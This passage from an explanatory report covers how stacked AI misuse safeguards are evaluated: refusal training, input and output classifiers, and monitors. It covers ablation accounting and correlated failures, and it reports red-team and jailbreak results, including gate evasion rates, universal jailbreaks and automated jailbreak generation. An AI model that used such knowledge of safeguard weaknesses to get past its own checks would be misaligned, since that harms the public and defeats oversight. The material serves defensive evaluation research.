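A verifier can divide each column into three kinds of result:

missing protection = rate with everything on

unique protection from one safeguard = rate with only that safeguard off − rate with everything on

shared protection = rate with everything off − missing protection − all the unique protection

For weapons questions, 2 points are missing, 8 are unique to a single safeguard, and 90 are shared. For phishing emails, refusal alone provides 95 points, and no other safeguard backs it up. In the rare language, 90 points are missing and the output classifier provides the other 10. This accounting assumes that switching a safeguard off never makes the system safer. A negative value for unique or shared protection indicates that this assumption is wrong.

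These sums need only five of the eight rows. The other three show which safeguards compensate for each other's loss. On weapons questions, removing both classifiers raises harmful compliance to 28 per cent, while removing refusal and either classifier raises it to only 12 per cent. The classifiers therefore overlap more with each other than with refusal, and a weakness they share would be the most serious.

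Averaging over the combinations would hide this. *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions*, a 2026 historical review, describes two schools of thought in medicine. One, which began in the UK, uses factorial trials only when researchers assume that the treatments do not interact. The other, which comes from the statistical theory of experimental design, recommends them whether or not the treatments interact. Safeguard testing needs the second approach because overlap between safeguards is an interaction. In the two-classifier example, A stops 900 requests when B is off but only 50 more when B is on. Its average effect is 475 requests, which is wrong for both settings.

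Each added safeguard doubles the number of on/off combinations, so ten safeguards have 1,024. Researchers in other fields save effort by testing a chosen fraction of the combinations. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) starts from 8 of the 16 combinations of four components, which keeps each component's average effect separate from the interactions between pairs. But these 8 all have an even number of components on, so none has exactly one component off. A verifier who used the same design could not directly measure any safeguard's unique protection.

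Recording each classifier's verdicts can be a better shortcut. If the classifiers only block, the verifier can run them all on the same exchanges without blocking anything, then calculate what each combination would have stopped. Refusal needs its own runs because it changes the answer, so two sets of runs can replace the eight in the table. This works for fixed, single-turn requests. In a longer conversation, a blocked user may change their next message, which the recorded exchange would not show.

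### Off switches that combine two parts

A single switch sometimes disables more than one component. *The Model Proposes, the Code Disposes* (2026) describes a security-testing agent with an AI verifier and fixed rules for acting on the verifier's verdicts. The researchers first switched off both together, so they could not tell which had produced the effect. They then planned a 2×2 experiment with five runs of each combination on each of two deliberately vulnerable applications, 40 runs in all, and fixed their hypotheses and statistical tests in advance.

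In that experiment, the switch for the rules was more reliable than the switch for the verifier. Software enforced the rules' on/off setting, and the logs recorded it for every verdict. The researchers controlled the verifier only through a sentence in the agent's configuration, which they acknowledge as a limitation. In a safety test, an instruction to ignore a safeguard is an unreliable way to disable it unless the logs confirm that the safeguard had no effect.

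*Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI* (2026) compares a business system's outer safety layers as a group and leaves the full set of single-layer tests for future work. Those tests would run each layer's ablation only on the scenarios relevant to it, for example by removing permission checks only in scenarios about unauthorised actions. This would require fewer tests, but it would miss any protection a layer provides outside its intended scope.

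### A factorial study with 11,700 trials

*Factorial Ablation for Causal Isolation of Runtime Alignment Mechanisms in Autonomous AI* (Ludvig, 2026) applies the design to safety components that operate while a system runs. The original 3×2×2 experiment crossed three types of safety gate with two generators of tempting requests and two states of a ledger. Ludvig later added a sham gate as a control, which made the design 4×2×2. The study has 11,700 trials in total.

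Gate type had by far the largest effect, with a partial eta squared of 0.924. This means it accounted for 92.4 per cent of the variation left after setting aside the other factors and their interactions. The result is strong evidence of efficacy in the test system, but not of coverage.

The gate's other results show that efficacy and coverage can differ widely. It caught 99.4 per cent of 720 unseen benchmark items. It also caught 88.4 per cent of paraphrases with no trigger words, while a keyword filter caught none. But human red-teamers, who test safeguards by trying to get past them, evaded it 51.3 per cent of the time, an adaptive language model 46 per cent, and an automated attack 94 per cent. Ludvig presents the testing method as the contribution and does not claim that the gate is robust.

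Even the benchmark results varied by source. In an earlier version of the study, with 9,100 trials, Ludvig reported that the gate caught 99.5 per cent of HarmBench requests but 93.0 per cent of those in SimpleSafetyTests. The miss rate was 14 times as high on SimpleSafetyTests.

The gate was a text encoder with 23 million parameters and three simple output layers, far smaller than a classifier made from a modern chat model. The size of its effect may not carry over to a deployed assistant, where the model's own refusals would stop many of the same requests. Of the three factors, only the gate is clearly a safeguard, so the experiment provides little evidence about how much separate safeguards overlap. Two independent replications and tests on four architectures support the method more than they support any particular number.

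### Anthropic's classifiers, switched on and off

Sharma and colleagues tested an input and an output classifier that Anthropic had trained on rules about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They ran a random tenth of the prompts from an earlier red-teaming programme, adding safeguards in succession. They counted an attack as successful if the answer had at least half the detail of a helpful-only model's answer.

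| Safeguards | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| None (helpful-only model) | About 16% |
| Refusal training | About 14% |
| Refusal training and input classifier | 2% |
| Refusal training and both classifiers | 0.5% |

The rate without safeguards is low, probably because the red-teamers changed the questions so much trying to get past the classifiers that many no longer asked for the harmful information. They also wrote the prompts against a system that already had refusal training, which may be why refusal seems to add so little.

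The input classifier appears to contribute 12 points and the output classifier only 1.5, but these figures depend on their order. The output classifier might have stopped most of the same attacks if it had come first. The missing test, with the output classifier on and the input classifier off, would also show how much their misses overlap. A rate of 3.5 per cent in that test would be consistent with independent misses, since (2 / 14) × (3.5 / 14) × 14 = 0.5. A lower rate would mean that the classifiers tend to miss the same attacks.

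In a second experiment, Sharma and colleagues tested improved classifiers on chemical weapons alone. They kept only attacks that worked on a helpful-only model, so the success rate without safeguards was close to 100 per cent. Refusal training reduced it to 86 per cent, and the classifiers to less than 5 per cent. The classifiers increased refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. This increase matters because a system can achieve low harmful compliance by blocking almost everything. The earlier prototype had refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic.

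These evaluations do not break the results down by harm category. The closest substitute is the red-teaming results for each of ten target questions, which ranged from 4 successful reports for the hardest question to more than 30 for the easiest. All ten questions concerned the same group of weapons, so the results show only that protection was uneven within that domain.

Cunningham and colleagues compared the next versions of the system by how many high-risk vulnerabilities red-teamers found.

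| System | Red-team queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 queries | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Production system | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

This comparison is between versions, with no arm that had the classifiers off. The improvement is encouraging, but the counts are small. If the first and last systems were equally robust, there would still be about a 15 per cent chance that the last had at most one of their combined 14 vulnerabilities. The underlying models also differed, and Anthropic changed the questions and payments between rounds.

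The definition of a high-risk vulnerability matters more for coverage. An attack counted only if it obtained detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions, so one that reliably obtained five would not appear in the table. That definition suits the threat Anthropic had in mind, a universal jailbreak that helps a non-expert through every step of making a weapon, but it would not suit a harm that a single answer is enough to enable.

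Independent testing shows larger differences between categories. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports finding universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested. The expert time needed to find jailbreaks for biological misuse rose from 10 minutes for one system to more than 7 hours for another released six months later. Jailbreaks for other kinds of misuse took much less time on the same model. AISI explains that an added monitor may cover only one category of request. Even within a category, some systems answered certain malicious requests without a jailbreak.

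### When safeguards miss the same requests

If two safeguards each miss 10 per cent of harmful requests, it is tempting to multiply the rates and conclude that only 1 per cent get past both. This is valid only if the misses are independent. For miss rates a and b and a correlation ρ between the misses,

share missed by both = ab + ρ√(a(1 − a) × b(1 − b))

| Correlation between misses | Missed by both, out of 1,000 |
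|---|---|
| 0 | 10 |
| 0.44 | 50 |
| 1 | 100 |

The middle row is the earlier example with classifiers A and B. They let through five times as many requests as the multiplication predicts.

A few difficult pathways can make safeguards' misses strongly correlated even when the safeguards do not influence each other. Suppose three safeguards each miss 1 per cent of ordinary requests and 91 per cent of unusual ones, and a tenth of the test requests are unusual. Each safeguard then misses 10 per cent overall, and multiplying the three overall rates gives 0.1 per cent, or 1 request in 1,000. But all three miss 0.91³, or 75 per cent, of the unusual requests, so about 75 requests in 1,000 get through, nearly all of them on the unusual pathway. Multiplying the rates within each pathway gives the right answer here.

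There is some direct evidence that different kinds of safeguard fail more independently than similar ones. Cunningham and colleagues scored about 7,000 jailbreak exchanges with two external classifiers and with a probe that reads the protected model's activations. The probe's scores correlated less with an external classifier's scores than the two external classifiers' scores did with each other, although all three had learned from similar data. Combining the probe with an external classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two external classifiers.

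The researchers chose the weights for each combination on the test data, although equal weights did almost as well for the probe and its partner. The measured correlation covers the ranking of all the exchanges, so it only indirectly shows how often both safeguards miss the same harmful exchange. A more useful figure for a verifier would be the number of harmful exchanges that both miss, divided by the number expected from multiplying their miss rates. In the two-classifier example, this is 50 / 10, or 5.

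Similarly, in earlier experiments, two guards that could read only text both failed on requests inside images, and Karne's monitors mostly caught requests that the model would have refused anyway. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) extends the argument to whole approaches to alignment. If several techniques fail under the same conditions, combining them gives no protection under those conditions, however many are used.

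The same assumption of independence can affect estimates of real-world harm. Sharma and colleagues explain the benefit of their classifiers with a model they describe as illustrative, in which an attacker has a 60 per cent chance of getting a detailed answer at each step of a many-step process. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting detailed answers at all ten steps of a ten-step process is 0.6¹⁰, or 0.6 per cent. If one jailbreak either works on every step or fails on every step, the chance is 60 per cent. Universal jailbreaks are dangerous because they make the steps succeed together.

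### What official guidance and safety cases require

AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* (2025) recommends five steps. Developers should state what the safeguards must prevent and which attackers they are considering, describe the safeguards, document evidence that they are sufficient, plan regular reassessment, and decide whether the evidence and the plan justify the claim of sufficiency. It also recommends that third parties gather or assess some of the evidence.

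The guidance accepts red-teaming of all the safeguards together or of individual components. Assessing coverage requires the combined test, because only it shows what gets through the deployed system. Component tests become useful when they use the same requests, so that a verifier can count the overlap between components.

A safety case organises such evidence into a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works through one for a hypothetical developer. It compares a helpful-only model with the safeguarded system and measures the safeguards by how much they delay an attacker.

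Suppose a novice needs answers to 100 harmful requests and could get 5 a day from the helpful-only model, which would take 20 days. If getting past the safeguards for those requests takes another 60 days, the novice has the same chance of success on day 80 as they would have had on day 20 without safeguards. The reduction in risk then depends on how many people would persist for 80 days.

AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* (2025) notes that testing all the safeguards at once is often impractical, so Clymer and colleagues measure account bans separately. In the main test, red-teamers keep their accounts, but the developer records when the system would have banned them. A second team measures how long it takes to get around a ban, and the developer adds that time for each recorded ban. This is better than multiplying two success rates, because an attack that avoids detection also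 avoids the added time.

The safety case also needs evidence that the test requests represent the ones real attackers would make. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that this is hard when there are many routes to harm. They suggest testing tasks that are especially easy to obtain or close to harmless uses, reasoning that if red-teamers cannot unlock those, they probably cannot unlock the rest of the category. The developer would have to support that assumption with data or expert judgement. It could easily fail, since AISI found that some systems answer certain requests directly, even in categories they defend.

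The final requirement is a plan for when the safeguards stop working. The hypothetical developer keeps red-teaming after release and promises to correct a dangerous deployment within one month. In the example simulation, risk takes three months to cross the permitted threshold after a universal jailbreak appears, so one month is enough, but it would not be for a harm that needs only a few answers. New attacks also continue to appear. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.
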